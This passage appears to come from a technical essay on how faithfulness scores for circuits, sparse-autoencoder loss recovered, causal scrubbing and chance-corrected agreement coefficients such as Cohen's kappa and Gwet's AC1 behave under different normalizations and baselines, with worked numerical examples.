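Scoring each prompt separately gives each prompt its own range. Let r = c − f be the model's effect on a prompt, meaning how much its output metric changes between the corrupted prompt and the original, and let a = m − f be the circuit's effect. Then S = a / r, and

|1 − S| = |r − a| / |r|

A narrow range magnifies gaps here as it does for a whole task, but single prompts can have far narrower ranges. If the model's effect is 0.1 logits, a gap of 0.4 costs 4. (Cohen's kappa has the same weakness when the expected agreement is close to 1.)

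Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) studied the extreme scores that result in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. They measured unfaithfulness, defined as |1 − S|, for GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement. They searched for a separate circuit for each prompt, so a poor score could not come from forcing different prompts to share one circuit. With a target of 826 edges, most prompts from one template had low unfaithfulness, but one prompt had an unfaithfulness of 20. Its unfaithfulness was 0.267 with only 31 edges and about 80 at another, larger size.

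The low value at 31 edges is as suspect as the high ones. Wu and colleagues note that a small circuit can match the model on one prompt by chance while computing something quite different. To reduce this noise, they assigned each circuit size the highest unfaithfulness found at that size or any larger one.

They then computed rank correlations, which measure whether two quantities tend to rise together. Unfaithfulness was negatively correlated with the size of the model's effect, so the worst scores came from prompts where that effect was close to zero. The raw gap |r − a| was positively correlated with that size, so the circuit's output tended to be closer to the model's on those same prompts. The pattern mostly held for three tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. On Greater-Than, the raw gap tended to rise and then fall as the model's effect grew, and the researchers excluded the top 30%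 of each template's range of effects when computing that correlation. They conclude that the extreme values are "merely a consequence of normalization" and that the variation between prompts is largely benign.

The negative correlation only weakly supports this conclusion, because unfaithfulness has the model's effect in its denominator and would tend to fall as the effect grows anyway. The positive correlation is better evidence, since the raw gap involves no division. But they also found that when the model's effect is small, importance is spread over more edges, so a circuit of fixed size contains a smaller share of the total. The circuit therefore does omit relatively more of the computation on these prompts. The omission barely changes the output, though, and an unfaithfulness of 20 greatly exaggerates the problem.

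### Four averages of the same results

Small denominators matter most when researchers combine prompts into one number. Take an invented example with three prompts.

| Prompt | Model's effect | Circuit's effect | Ratio | Clamped ratio | NDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean | | | 2.27 | 0.93 | 0.60 |

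A fourth option is to add up the effects before dividing, which gives a ratio of sums:

(3.6 + 3.6 + 0.5) / (4 + 4 + 0.1) = 7.7 / 8.1 = 0.95

The circuit misses the model by 0.4 on every prompt, so the four results differ only in how they treat the third prompt. The mean of ratios is also very unstable. If the circuit's effect on the third prompt were −0.3, still 0.4 from the model's, the mean of ratios would drop from 2.27 to −0.40, the clamped mean from 0.93 to 0.60, and the ratio of sums from 0.95 to 0.85. The mean NDF would stay at 0.60.

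Adding prompts does not reliably fix this. If the model's effect can come arbitrarily close to zero, the mean of the ratios may not converge to a finite value. Wu and Barez found that plain normalized scores on MMLU's astronomy questions still fluctuated widely between circuit sizes after averaging over all 152 questions.

The ratio of sums avoids the problem because it is a weighted mean of the ratios, with the model's effects as the weights:

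Σa / Σr = Σ(r × S) / Σr

In the example, the first two prompts have 49% of the weight each and the third has about 1%. Wang and colleagues and Hanna and colleagues both averaged in this way. Wu and colleagues recommend it partly because it gives little weight to prompts with small effects, where they consider bad scores an artefact. It also matches the usual search methods, which average each edge's importance over all prompts and so look for a circuit that recovers the total effect. This match makes the score fair to the search method, but readers may still want to know about something other than the total effect.

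The ratio of sums has a cost, because errors in opposite directions cancel. In the example, the circuit falls short by 0.4 twice and overshoots by 0.4 once, and the score registers only the net shortfall of 0.4. In a worse case, the model has an effect of 4 on each of four prompts, and the circuit has effects of 6, 2, 6 and 2. The ratio of sums is a perfect 1.00, and the mean NDF is 0.50. Adding up the absolute gaps prevents the cancellation and still avoids dividing by small numbers:

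1 − Σ|r − a| / Σ|r|

This gives 1 − 1.2 / 8.1 = 0.85 for the three prompts and 0.50 for the four. It still puts little weight on prompts where the model's effect is small, so it cannot show whether a circuit explains them.

### Bad prompts behind a good average

An average can hide a few serious failures. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, argue that this matters if people want to use circuits for safety guarantees, because an attacker or an optimization process can seek out those failures. They tested the published circuits for IOI, docstring completion and Greater-Than by pairing each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones. For each of the million pairs, they computed the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's, without normalizing the result.

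| Circuit | Mean KL divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst IOI pairs often involved a romantic object (a kiss or a necklace). Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that components outside the circuit become active only in such contexts. If so, the circuit is missing a mechanism whose absence would barely affect an average over all objects. For docstrings, seven of the ten worst pairs shared one corrupted prompt, which contained a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the clean prompt didn't contain it.

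These results depend on a harsher ablation than the original IOI test, which changed only the names. Here the corrupted prompt could also have a different place and object, and this mismatch probably causes some of the divergence, including the high means. The "file" failures show that information from the corrupted prompt is affecting the output, so they are evidence about the replacement values as well as the circuit.

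The Greater-Than circuit did better. Even in its ten worst pairs, its most likely answer was the same as the model's. In those pairs, the clean prompt had a late year, such as 94, and the corrupted prompt had a very early one, such as 01. The model allows few completions for the first and nearly all for the second, so its outputs on the two prompts differ as much as possible.

The prompts with the largest raw gaps therefore differ from those with the largest normalized gaps. Raw gaps tend to be largest where the model's effect is large, as on Greater-Than, and normalized gaps where the effect is close to zero, as in the case with an unfaithfulness of 80. If a prompt has a large gap on both measures, the size of the model's effect is much less likely to be the reason.

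The maximum is fragile because it can only grow as researchers test more prompts. As an alternative, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso show how to bound a high percentile. With 1,282 independent samples, the 52nd-largest divergence is at or above the true 95th percentile with 95% probability. The sixth-largest of 1,049 samples gives the same guarantee for the 99th percentile. Because their own million pairs reuse the same 1,000 prompts on each side, they suggest counting the pairs as only 1,000 independent samples.

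### Uncertainty, and what clamping changes

In Asiaee's framework, Certified Interventional Fidelity, researchers first state their estimand, the quantity they would get with unlimited data. The estimand must be the average of a bounded score over stated distributions of prompts and interventions. On this view, the 0.93 and 0.60 in the three-prompt example estimate different quantities, so collecting more data would not make them converge.

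If researchers fix the number of prompts n in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval around the measured average with a half-width of

√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

where δ is the permitted chance of error. With δ = 5%, a half-width of 0.05 requires 738 prompts. But people often watch the results come in and stop when they look good, and the 5% guarantee does not cover that. A confidence sequence does. It provides an interval after every prompt, and there is at least a 95% chance that all of these intervals contain the true average.

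The simple way to build one is to divide the 5% among all possible stopping points. This widens the interval, giving a half-width of 0.070 after 2,000 prompts, compared with 0.030 for a sample size fixed in advance. Asiaee also uses a version based on betting. For each candidate value of the average, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and makes bets that would be fair if the candidate were correct. If it is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, so the candidate can be ruled out if the gambler gets there. This happens quickly when scores vary little between prompts. In the IOI experiments, the half-width after 2,000 prompts was about 0.005.

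Those experiments copied the outputs of 3 to 13 heads from a clean run into a corrupted one and measured how much of the logit difference returned. The average clamped scores were between 0.959 and 0.972. For the 13-head circuit, the betting method confirmed an average of at least 0.90 after 102 prompts, while the simple method needed 1,875. The three-head circuit passed the same threshold after 110 prompts. Its heads copy the name to the output, so their clean activations already contain the result of the earlier steps. Asiaee acknowledges that a narrow interval doesn't make the score a good test of the mechanism.

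The framework also lets researchers concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail and then reweight the results so the average still reflects the original distribution. On a small image classifier, this did not reduce the number of tests needed. A sampler that learned from earlier failures needed a median of 118 tests to show that a poor explanation scored below 0.70, while random sampling needed 88. The same sampler needed 3,800 tests to confirm that a good explanation scored at least 0.90, while random sampling needed 1,217.

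The guarantees require bounded scores, which is why Asiaee clamps them. He considers clamping often acceptable because extreme values can come from unnatural interventions. But it changes the estimand:

mean clamped score = mean score − mean excess above 1 + mean shortfall below 0

If a circuit scores 0.8 on half the prompts and 1.2 on the other half, its mean is 1 and its clamped mean is 0.9. If a useless circuit scores −0.2 and 0.2 equally often, its mean is 0 and its clamped mean is 0.1. With clamping, variation between prompts therefore lowers the average scores of good circuits and raises those of bad ones. NDF has the same property, with means of 0.8 and 0.1 in these two cases. Random circuits in Wu and Barez's multiple-choice tests had an average NDF of about 0.1 to 0.2, so an NDF of 0.2 does not mean that a circuit explains a fifth of the model's behavior.

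Clamping also hides overshoot, however many prompts are sampled. If a circuit doubles the model's effect on every prompt, the confidence sequence will converge to a perfect score of 1. NDF would give that circuit 0, and it already lies between 0 and 1, so the same confidence sequences apply without clamping. Because NDF cannot exceed 1, a mean of at least 0.95 also implies that the circuit misses the model by half the range or more on at most 10% of prompts.

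The ratio of sums offers no such limit, and it is not an average of per-prompt scores, so the framework does not cover it as it stands. A small rearrangement helps. As long as the model's total effect is positive, a ratio of sums of at least 0.9 is equivalent to

mean of (a − 0.9r) ≥ 0

which involves no division. When the metric is a difference in probabilities, a and r are bounded and a confidence sequence can test this inequality after rescaling. Logit differences have no fixed bounds, so they need either a cut-off or further assumptions about how often extreme values occur.

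## Reference points for sparse autoencoders and other loss-based scores

A circuit usually applies to one narrow task, but a sparse autoencoder is meant to represent a layer's activations on any text. Researchers therefore test it on general next-token prediction by measuring the model's cross-entropy loss. This loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so lower is better. If the loss rises by 0.3, the geometric mean of p falls to about 74% of its earlier value.

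### Loss recovered

The usual test takes three runs on the same text. The first uses the intact model. In the second, the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the activations at one site, such as the output of layer 12, and the rest of the model carries on from there. In the third, zeros replace the same activations. Then

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_recon) / (L_zero − L_intact)

This is the normalized score with the zero-ablated loss as the floor and the intact model's loss as the ceiling. The floor is the larger number because a higher loss means worse predictions.

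The measure goes back to *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which extracted features from a one-layer transformer. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) applied it to MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream of larger models. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that covers more than 200 autoencoders, includes it as one of eight metrics. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) still uses it with the same floor.

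The formula stayed the same over those years, but researchers often applied it to different parts of the model. Bricken and colleagues worked on the neurons of a single MLP. Zeroing an MLP removes one component, while zeroing the residual stream removes everything the model has computed about the text up to that layer.

### Why a zeroed residual stream is a poor floor

If a model's loss rises from 3.0 to 3.3 with the reconstruction in place, the increase is 0.3 whatever floor is used, but the score varies a lot with the choice of floor.

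| Loss at the floor | Calculation | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | (12 − 3.3) / (12 − 3.0) | 97% |
| 6 | (6 − 3.3) / (6 − 3.0) | 90% |
| 4 | (4 − 3.3) / (4 − 3.0) | 70% |

With the floor at 12, a reconstruction that did three times as much damage would still score 90%.

The loss floor in a real model can be higher than 12. In Mendoza-Smith's experiments, zeroing the residual stream of Qwen2.5-3B raised the loss from 2.29 to 15.98 at layer 12 and to 23.30 at layer 24. Both losses are much worse than that of a uniform guess over the model's roughly 150,000 tokens, which would be about 11.9.

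Replacing the activations with zeros at every position gives the later layers the same input throughout the text. In most current language models, those layers then make the same prediction at every position, whatever the text. The best fixed prediction would match how often each token occurs. The zeroed model's prediction instead depends on how the later layers respond to an input that did not occur in training, and it can assign high probability to the wrong tokens.

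The size of the error differs between layers, so scores from different layers are hard to compare. Mendoza-Smith compared ordinary "dense" autoencoders with a compressed design that stores far fewer learned values. The last column below is calculated from the published scores and losses.

| Autoencoder in Qwen2.5-3B | Zero-ablated loss | Loss recovered | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed, layer 12 | 15.98 | 0.828 | 2.35 |
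| Compressed, layer 24 | 23.30 | 0.875 | 2.63 |
| Dense, layer 12 | 15.98 | 0.983 | 0.23 |
| Dense, layer 24 | 23.30 | 0.936 | 1.34 |

The compressed autoencoder scores higher at layer 24 than at layer 12, although it raises the loss more at layer 24. The dense autoencoders in the small model Pythia-70M show the same reversal, scoring 0.938 at layer 1 with a rise in loss of about 0.34, and 0.947 at layer 3 with a rise of about 0.49. The absolute scores are also misleading. A score of 0.828 accompanies a rise in loss of 2.35, which means that the actual next token gets about a tenth of its former probability.

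A score can be poor even when the floor is high. At the last layer of Pythia-70M, the dense autoencoder scored −0.550, so its reconstruction was worse than replacing the activations with zeros. Mendoza-Smith attributes this to the difficulty of reconstructing the final layer without disrupting the step that turns activations into token predictions.

### The GPT-4 autoencoder

An autoencoder can score well relative to zero ablation and still make the model much worse. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) describes an autoencoder with 16 million features trained on GPT-4's residual stream. It recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zero ablation, but with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4's loss was only as good as that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

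Both figures describe the same run. The missing 1.8% is a share of a very wide range of loss. On the ranges measured in Qwen2.5-3B, 1.8% would raise the loss by 0.25 or 0.38, depending on the layer. Lowering a model's loss by that much usually takes several times more compute, so Gao and colleagues argued that equivalent compute is a more natural scale than the share of loss recovered.

To compute it, researchers first train a series of models of different sizes in the same way and fit a curve that relates loss to compute. Then they find the point on the curve where the loss equals L_recon. The result depends on the slope of the curve. As an invented example, let the loss be 1.7 + A / C^α, where C is compute and A and α are constants. A rise from 3.0 to 3.3 increases the part above 1.7 from 1.3 to 1.6, and the equivalent share of compute is

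(1.3 / 1.6)^(1/α)

This gives 25% if α is 0.15 and 13% if α is 0.10. The same damage can therefore look twice as bad in a model family whose loss falls more slowly with compute.

Few groups outside the large AI developers can train such a series for the model they are studying. The measure also doesn't show what kind of damage the reconstruction does. A large model with a flawed reconstruction and a small intact model may have the same loss but fail on different text. A figure of 10% therefore doesn't mean that the autoencoder lost 90% of the model's abilities.

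### Other reference points

Using the average activation instead of zeros gives a more reasonable floor. The average is closer to what the later layers normally receive, though these layers still get the same input at every position and so make one fixed prediction. As with circuits, the score then depends on the text that researchers average over. The fixed prediction with the lowest possible loss matches the token frequencies of the test text, and those frequencies could also serve as a floor. Computing this floor requires only counting tokens, and it is the same at every layer.

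Mean ablation can fail as a floor when the target is a single component's output. Rajamanoharan and colleagues got scores above 1 for the attention output at layer 27 of Gemma-7B. They found that mean ablation at this site lowered the loss, and that their evaluation text differed from Gemma's training data. With the mean as the floor, the floor would have had a lower loss than the ceiling, so the range would have had the wrong sign.

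The choice between zero and the mean also affects measures that don't use the model's predictions. Gao and colleagues divide an autoencoder's squared reconstruction error by the error from always predicting the mean activation. Mendoza-Smith divides the length of the error by the length of the activation, so an output of zeros gets an error of 1. If activations share a large constant part, an autoencoder can do well on Mendoza-Smith's measure just by learning that constant.

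A small relative error doesn't ensure good predictions. With the compressed autoencoder in Pythia-70M, relative error fell from 0.570 at layer 1 to 0.375 at the last layer, but loss recovered also fell, from 0.738 to −0.347.

Researchers can also report the rise in loss, L_recon − L_intact, with no floor. This takes two runs and preserves the size of the damage. The rise has no upper limit, so readers have to know what a rise of 0.3 means for that model. It can also hide changes, because better predictions on some tokens offset worse ones on others. A negative value shows only that the reconstruction predicts the test text better than the intact model does, as in the Gemma case.

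KL divergence from the intact model avoids this cancellation. Suppose the intact model gives the actual next word a probability of 60%, a reasonable alternative 39% and a nonsensical word 1%. If the reconstruction swaps the last two probabilities, the loss on that word does not change, but the KL divergence is 1.39. The two measures would agree on average if the test text were sampled from the intact model.

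Computing KL divergence requires the full set of output probabilities from both runs, which is a lot of data when the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens. KL divergence counts every departure from the model's output as an error, including improvements, which is appropriate when the aim is to explain the model. But it has no natural upper limit either, so researchers who convert it into a percentage again have to choose a floor.

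### When zero ablation does no harm

Researchers could reasonably keep zero ablation as the floor. It takes one extra run, requires no averages or series of trained models, and gives the same floor to anyone who uses the same model, site and text. All autoencoders at one site share that floor, so the choice of floor cannot change their ranking. Karvonen and colleagues mostly use loss recovered this way, comparing designs within layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and within layer 8 of Pythia-160M.

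The defense applies to rankings, but not to ratios of scores, which change with the choice of floor. Mendoza-Smith reports that the compressed autoencoder at layer 12 of Qwen2.5-3B retains 84% of the dense autoencoder's loss recovered (0.828 / 0.983). With a uniform guess as the floor, the ratio would be about 77%. The compressed autoencoder raises the loss ten times as much as the dense one.

A better floor also would not fix the ranking when loss is the wrong criterion. Karvonen and colleagues call the trade-off between reconstruction quality and sparsity necessary but not sufficient for judging autoencoders. The Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns features at several levels of generality, scored below some competitors on loss recovered but did best on several tests of whether features match separate concepts. In principle, an autoencoder with unlimited features could reconstruct everything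 perfectly by storing each activation as its own feature, without giving any insight into the model. Autoencoders trained on networks with random weights are another check on what good reconstruction means.

### Causal scrubbing and the shuffled floor

*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post by Lawrence Chan and colleagues at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, uses a recovered-loss score to test detailed hypotheses about how a network works. A hypothesis matches parts of the network with steps in a proposed algorithm. For example, if the hypothesis is that an attention head only detects whether a string starts with an opening parenthesis, researchers should be able to replace the head's output with its output on any other string that starts the same way. Causal scrubbing makes all the replacements the hypothesis permits, working back from the output to the input. Parts that are irrelevant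 under the hypothesis get their activations from random inputs.

The score compares the resulting loss with two reference points:

(L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_intact)

The floor, L_shuffled, comes from the hypothesis that the model's output is unrelated to its input. Under this hypothesis, we can replace the output on one input with the output on any other, which amounts to shuffling the outputs among the correct answers. The floor is therefore the result of running the same test on an explanation with no content.

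A shuffled model keeps its confidence but loses its accuracy, so its loss is higher than that of an uninformed guess:

L_shuffled = H + average KL divergence from the base rates to the model's predictions

Here H is the loss from always predicting the base rates, which are how often each answer is correct. The floor is higher when the model is more confident.

This matters for one of Redwood Research's main examples, a small transformer that decides whether the parentheses in a string are balanced. Its loss was 0.0003 intact and 4.30 after shuffling. Since 26% of the strings were balanced, always predicting a 26% chance of balance gives a loss of 0.573. The first claim Redwood tested was that three attention heads pass the important information to the output. The second and third specified how those heads get it. The last two columns below are approximate conversions of the published scores.

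| Claims tested | Recovered, shuffled floor | Loss | Recovered, base-rate floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 0.30 | 47% |
| 1 and 2 | 88% | 0.52 | 10% |
| 1 and 3 | 84% | 0.69 | −20% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 72% | 1.22 | −113% |

On this task, any score below 87% means that the scrubbed model predicts worse than someone who knows only the base rate, so reading 72% as "mostly explained" is seriously misleading.

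The shuffled floor still has a rationale, because the aim is to explain why the model makes its predictions, and those predictions are confident. A scrubbed model can retain useful information and still have a very high loss because its wrong predictions are too confident. If researchers rescaled its outputs to make them less confident, it might well beat the base rate. Without rescaling, the loss reflects both missing information and misplaced confidence, and neither floor separates the two.

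Comparisons between hypotheses about the same model are safer. For example, for a two-layer model that continues repeated text, a first hypothesis recovered 35% of the performance and a revised one recovered 86%, with the same data and reference points.

Redwood's researchers came to doubt the absolute scores. One later commented under the post, "I don't really know what those numbers mean", and added that a score like 95% would have suggested that the explanation was basically correct. On the parentheses task, a score of 95% corresponds to a loss of about 0.22, which is 62% of the way from the base-rate guess's loss to the intact model's.

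## Kappa and other corrections for chance agreement

Some faithfulness scores count only matching answers and ignore logits and losses. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, counted how often a circuit gave the same name as GPT-2 small. Statisticians have proposed several corrections for chance agreement since the 1950s. On the same data, one correction can give 0.29 and another 0.91.

### Cohen's kappa

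Suppose two sources, A and B, answer yes or no to the same questions. In most of the statistical literature, these sources are people, called raters. A two-by-two table shows the share of questions with each pair of answers.

| | B says yes | B says no |
|---|---|---|
| A says yes | a | b |
| A says no | c | d |

The four shares add up to 1. The observed agreement is Po = a + d. The marginals are pA = a + b and pB = a + c, the rates of yes for A and B.

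The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960. He defined chance agreement as the agreement that the sources would reach if each kept its own rate of saying yes but A's answer gave no information about B's:

Pe = pA × pB + (1 − pA) × (1 − pB)

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

A negative kappa means that the answers match less often than independent answers would.

### Other models of chance

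*Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions* (Tian, Chinchilli and colleagues, 2024) reviews nine coefficients, most of which keep Cohen's formula but define Pe differently. The table compares the best-known ones, where p is the average of pA and pB.

| Coefficient | What counts as chance | Pe for yes-or-no answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Independent answers at each source's own rate | pA × pB + (1 − pA)(1 − pB) |
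| Scott's pi | Independent answers at one shared rate | p² + (1 − p)² |
| Bennett's S, or PABAK | Independent tosses of a fair coin | 1/2 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Matches in which at least one source guessed | 2p(1 − p) |

Cohen intended kappa to improve on Scott's pi (1955) by allowing the two sources to have different rates of yes. Scott's Pe exceeds Cohen's by (pA − pB)² / 2, so pi equals kappa when the marginals match and is lower when they don't. Krippendorff's alpha, another common coefficient, is almost identical to pi in large samples.

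Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein proposed S in 1954. They assumed that chance answers are spread evenly over all q categories, so Pe is 1/q, and with two categories S is 2Po − 1. Byrt, Bishop and Carlin reached the same two-category formula in 1993 by replacing a and d with their average, doing the same with b and c, and computing kappa from the adjusted table. They named the result the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK. S depends on how many categories researchers count. At 92% agreement, S is 0.84 with two categories and 0.89 if researchers add two more that neither source uses.

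AC1 comes from a model in which raters know the right answer to some items and toss a fair coin for the rest (Gwet, 2008, *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*). Raters can match by chance only if at least one of them guessed, and they match in half of those cases. So Pe is half the probability that at least one rater guessed.

Nobody can observe that probability, so Gwet approximates it with 4p(1 − p), which is 1 when yes and no are equally common and 0 when every answer is the same. He reasons that random guessing pushes answers towards an even split, so a lopsided split suggests that the raters rarely guessed. For K categories, *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives the chance term as the sum of p(1 − p) over all categories, divided by K − 1.

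If half of each source's answers are yes, all four versions of Pe are 1/2, so the coefficients are identical. They can differ greatly when one answer is much more common than the other.

### High agreement with a low kappa

Feinstein and Cicchetti described two paradoxes of kappa in 1990. One is that kappa can be low despite high agreement if both sources give one particular answer to most questions. The invented examples below each have 100 questions and 92 matching answers.

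| a | b | c | d | Agreement | Kappa | Pi | S | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 4 | 4 | 46 | 92% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 90 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 92% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

In the second row, 94% of the answers from each source are yes, so independent answers would match on 0.94² + 0.06², or 88.7%, of the questions. That leaves 11.3 percentage points between chance and perfect agreement, and the 8 points of disagreement are 71% of that gap.

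*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) gives two tables with 85% agreement. Kappa is 0.70 when the cells are 40, 9, 6 and 45, and 0.32 when they are 80, 10, 5 and 5. Kappa can even be negative when agreement is high. With cells of 90, 5, 5 and 0, the sources agree on 90% of the questions, but kappa is −0.05 because independent answers would have matched on 90.5%.

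### A higher kappa when the marginals diverge

The other paradox is that kappa can rise when the two sources' marginals move apart. Shankar and Bangdiwala compare two tables with 60% agreement.

| a | b | c | d | A says yes | B says yes | Kappa | Pi | S | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 60% | 70% | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 25 | 35 | 5 | 35 | 60% | 30% | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

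In the first row, both sources give more yes than no answers, and chance agreement is 54%. In the second, one gives mostly yes answers and the other mostly no, and chance agreement is 46%. Kappa doubles even though the sources now disagree about how common yes is.

Byrt, Bishop and Carlin describe these effects with two indices. The prevalence index, PI = a − d, is far from zero when both sources favor the same answer. The bias index, BI = b − c, is far from zero when their marginals differ. Rewriting Cohen's formula in these terms gives

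1 − kappa = 2(1 − Po) / (1 − PI² + BI²)

For a given level of agreement below 100%, a larger prevalence index lowers kappa and a larger bias index raises it. PABAK is the value kappa would have if both indices were zero, so it is 0.84 for both tables in the first pair and 0.20 for both tables in the second.

Dividing kappa by its highest possible value does not remove the second paradox. Cohen suggested this adjustment because unequal marginals make perfect agreement impossible. If A says yes to 60 of 100 questions, A and B can agree on at most 90 when B says yes to 70, and on at most 70 when B says yes to 30. The division gives kappas of 0.17 and 0.58 for these two cases, which are further apart than the original kappas.

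### The case against kappa's chance term

Gwet mainly objects that the formula for Pe treats every answer as a possible guess. If two doctors recognize healthy patients easily and most patients are healthy, their matching diagnoses raise Pe even though neither doctor guessed.

He makes the point formally with raters who are equally accurate on yes and no cases and whose errors are independent. The values below follow from his formulas for two raters who know the right answer to 90% of the items and toss a coin for the other 10%, so each is right 95% of the time.

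| True share of yes cases | Agreement | Kappa | S | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| 1% | 90.5% | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

The raters have the same skill in every row, but kappa falls from 0.81 to 0.14 as yes cases become rare. This is a serious defect if the goal is to measure the raters' skill. A researcher could test the same two people in two hospitals and wrongly conclude that they are much less reliable in one of them.

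In a 2011 article on the accuracy of maps, Pontius and Millones object instead that kappa's baseline takes the marginals as given, although a difference in marginals may be what researchers care about. They split disagreement into quantity, which comes from different totals, and allocation, which comes from giving the right number of yes answers to the wrong items. Both tables with 60% agreement have 40 points of disagreement. The one with the lower kappa has 10 points of quantity disagreement and 30 of allocation disagreement, and the other has the reverse. Kappa is therefore higher where most of the disagreement comes from the totals, and reporting the two figures separately would show this.

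### The case for a low kappa

Kappa's defenders reply that a low value is correct when the subjects are nearly all alike. Moons and Vandervieren (2023), in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one-or-more (hierarchical) nominal categories*, contrast Gwet's objection with the view of Kraemer and colleagues (2002) that high reliability is very hard to achieve in such a population. Reliability here means how well the ratings distinguish one subject from another, and raters can't show that they do this when the subjects differ so little.

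In Gwet's own model, when 1% of cases are yes cases, only 16% of a rater's yes answers are correct, because errors on the many no cases outnumber the real yes cases. When one rater says yes, the other agrees only 19% of the time. A researcher who needs to find the yes cases would be right to call these ratings unreliable, and the kappa of 0.14 reflects this unreliability better than the 90.5% agreement does.

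Kappa also has a simple meaning when the marginals are equal. It is the probability that B says yes when A says yes, minus the probability that B says yes when A says no. For the two tables with 92% agreement, this gives

0.92 − 0.08 = 0.84 for cells 46, 4, 4 and 46

0.96 − 0.67 = 0.29 for cells 90, 4, 4 and 2

In the second table, B usually answers yes whatever A answers, so A's answer helps little in predicting B's. S and AC1 don't reflect this. If both sources answered yes to 94% of the questions and their answers were independent, kappa would be 0, S would be 0.77 and AC1 would be 0.87.

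Vach argued in 2005 that kappa's dependence on prevalence does not matter. In *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, Vach and Gerke (2023) add that any reasonable measure has to depend on prevalence as well as agreement. If both raters say yes to 15% of the items, they can disagree on at most 30%, so their agreement cannot fall below 70%. If both say yes to half the items, it can fall to 0%.

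One of Gwet's examples supports both sides. Two raters, A and B, judge whether each of 125 people has a trait. Both say yes for 118 people, only A says no for two, and only B says no for the other five. They agree on 94.4% of the people, but pi is −0.03. Gwet finds this counterintuitive because he expects such raters to be highly reliable. But if the purpose of the ratings was to find the people without the trait, a value near zero is fair, because the raters never agreed on a no.

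A low kappa doesn't prove that the sources are poor, because it may depend on very few cases. Suppose two sources agree on 90 yes cases and 2 no cases, and disagree on 4 cases in each direction. Kappa is 0.29. Changing one joint no to a joint yes lowers it to 0.16, and the opposite change raises it to 0.39, while agreement stays at 92%. A test set with more no cases would show whether the sources can distinguish them from yes cases.

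Researchers can also report agreement on each answer separately, as Cicchetti and Feinstein themselves recommended:

agreement on yes = 2a / (2a + b + c)

agreement on no = 2d / (2d + b + c)

For cells 90, 4, 4 and 2, positive agreement is 96% and negative agreement is 33%. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* also recommends these two figures, as the most informative for clinicians. They show that agreement is low on the rare answer, which you can't tell from kappa alone. But they aren't corrected for chance, so readers still need the chance values for comparison. Two independent sources that each give 94% yes answers would score 94% and 6%.

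### Is AC1 a repair?

AC1 became popular as a version of kappa without the paradoxes. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013) applied both coefficients to diagnoses of personality disorders in 67 patients, and interpreted AC1 with a scale that Landis and Koch had proposed for kappa. On that scale, values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair" and values above 0.80 are "almost perfect". Many later researchers also used this scale for AC1, and some have criticized colleagues for still using kappa.

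Vach and Gerke argue that AC1 measures something different from kappa. If the rate of yes answers is p for both sources, AC1's chance term is 2p(1 − p), which is the probability that two independent answers disagree. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. As one answer becomes more common, expected agreement rises and expected disagreement falls, so for the same observed agreement kappa goes down and AC1 goes up.

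If two raters each say yes to 90% of the items and never agree on a no, they both say yes to 80% of the items and disagree on the other 20%. That is the lowest agreement possible with these marginals. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76, which the Landis and Koch scale would label "substantial" agreement.

Gwet could answer that 2p(1 − p) is his estimate of successful guessing, and its resemblance to expected disagreement is beside the point. His target is the share of items on which the raters agree without guessing, after removing the matches due to guesses. For the raters who toss a coin on 10% of items, this share is

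(0.9 × 0.9) / (1 − 0.5 × 0.19) = 0.90

where 0.19 is the probability that at least one of them guesses. AC1 comes very close to 0.90 when 1% of the cases are yes cases, and kappa is far below it. When half of them are yes cases, AC1 is only 0.81, because the approximation 4p(1 − p) then implies that somebody guesses on every item.

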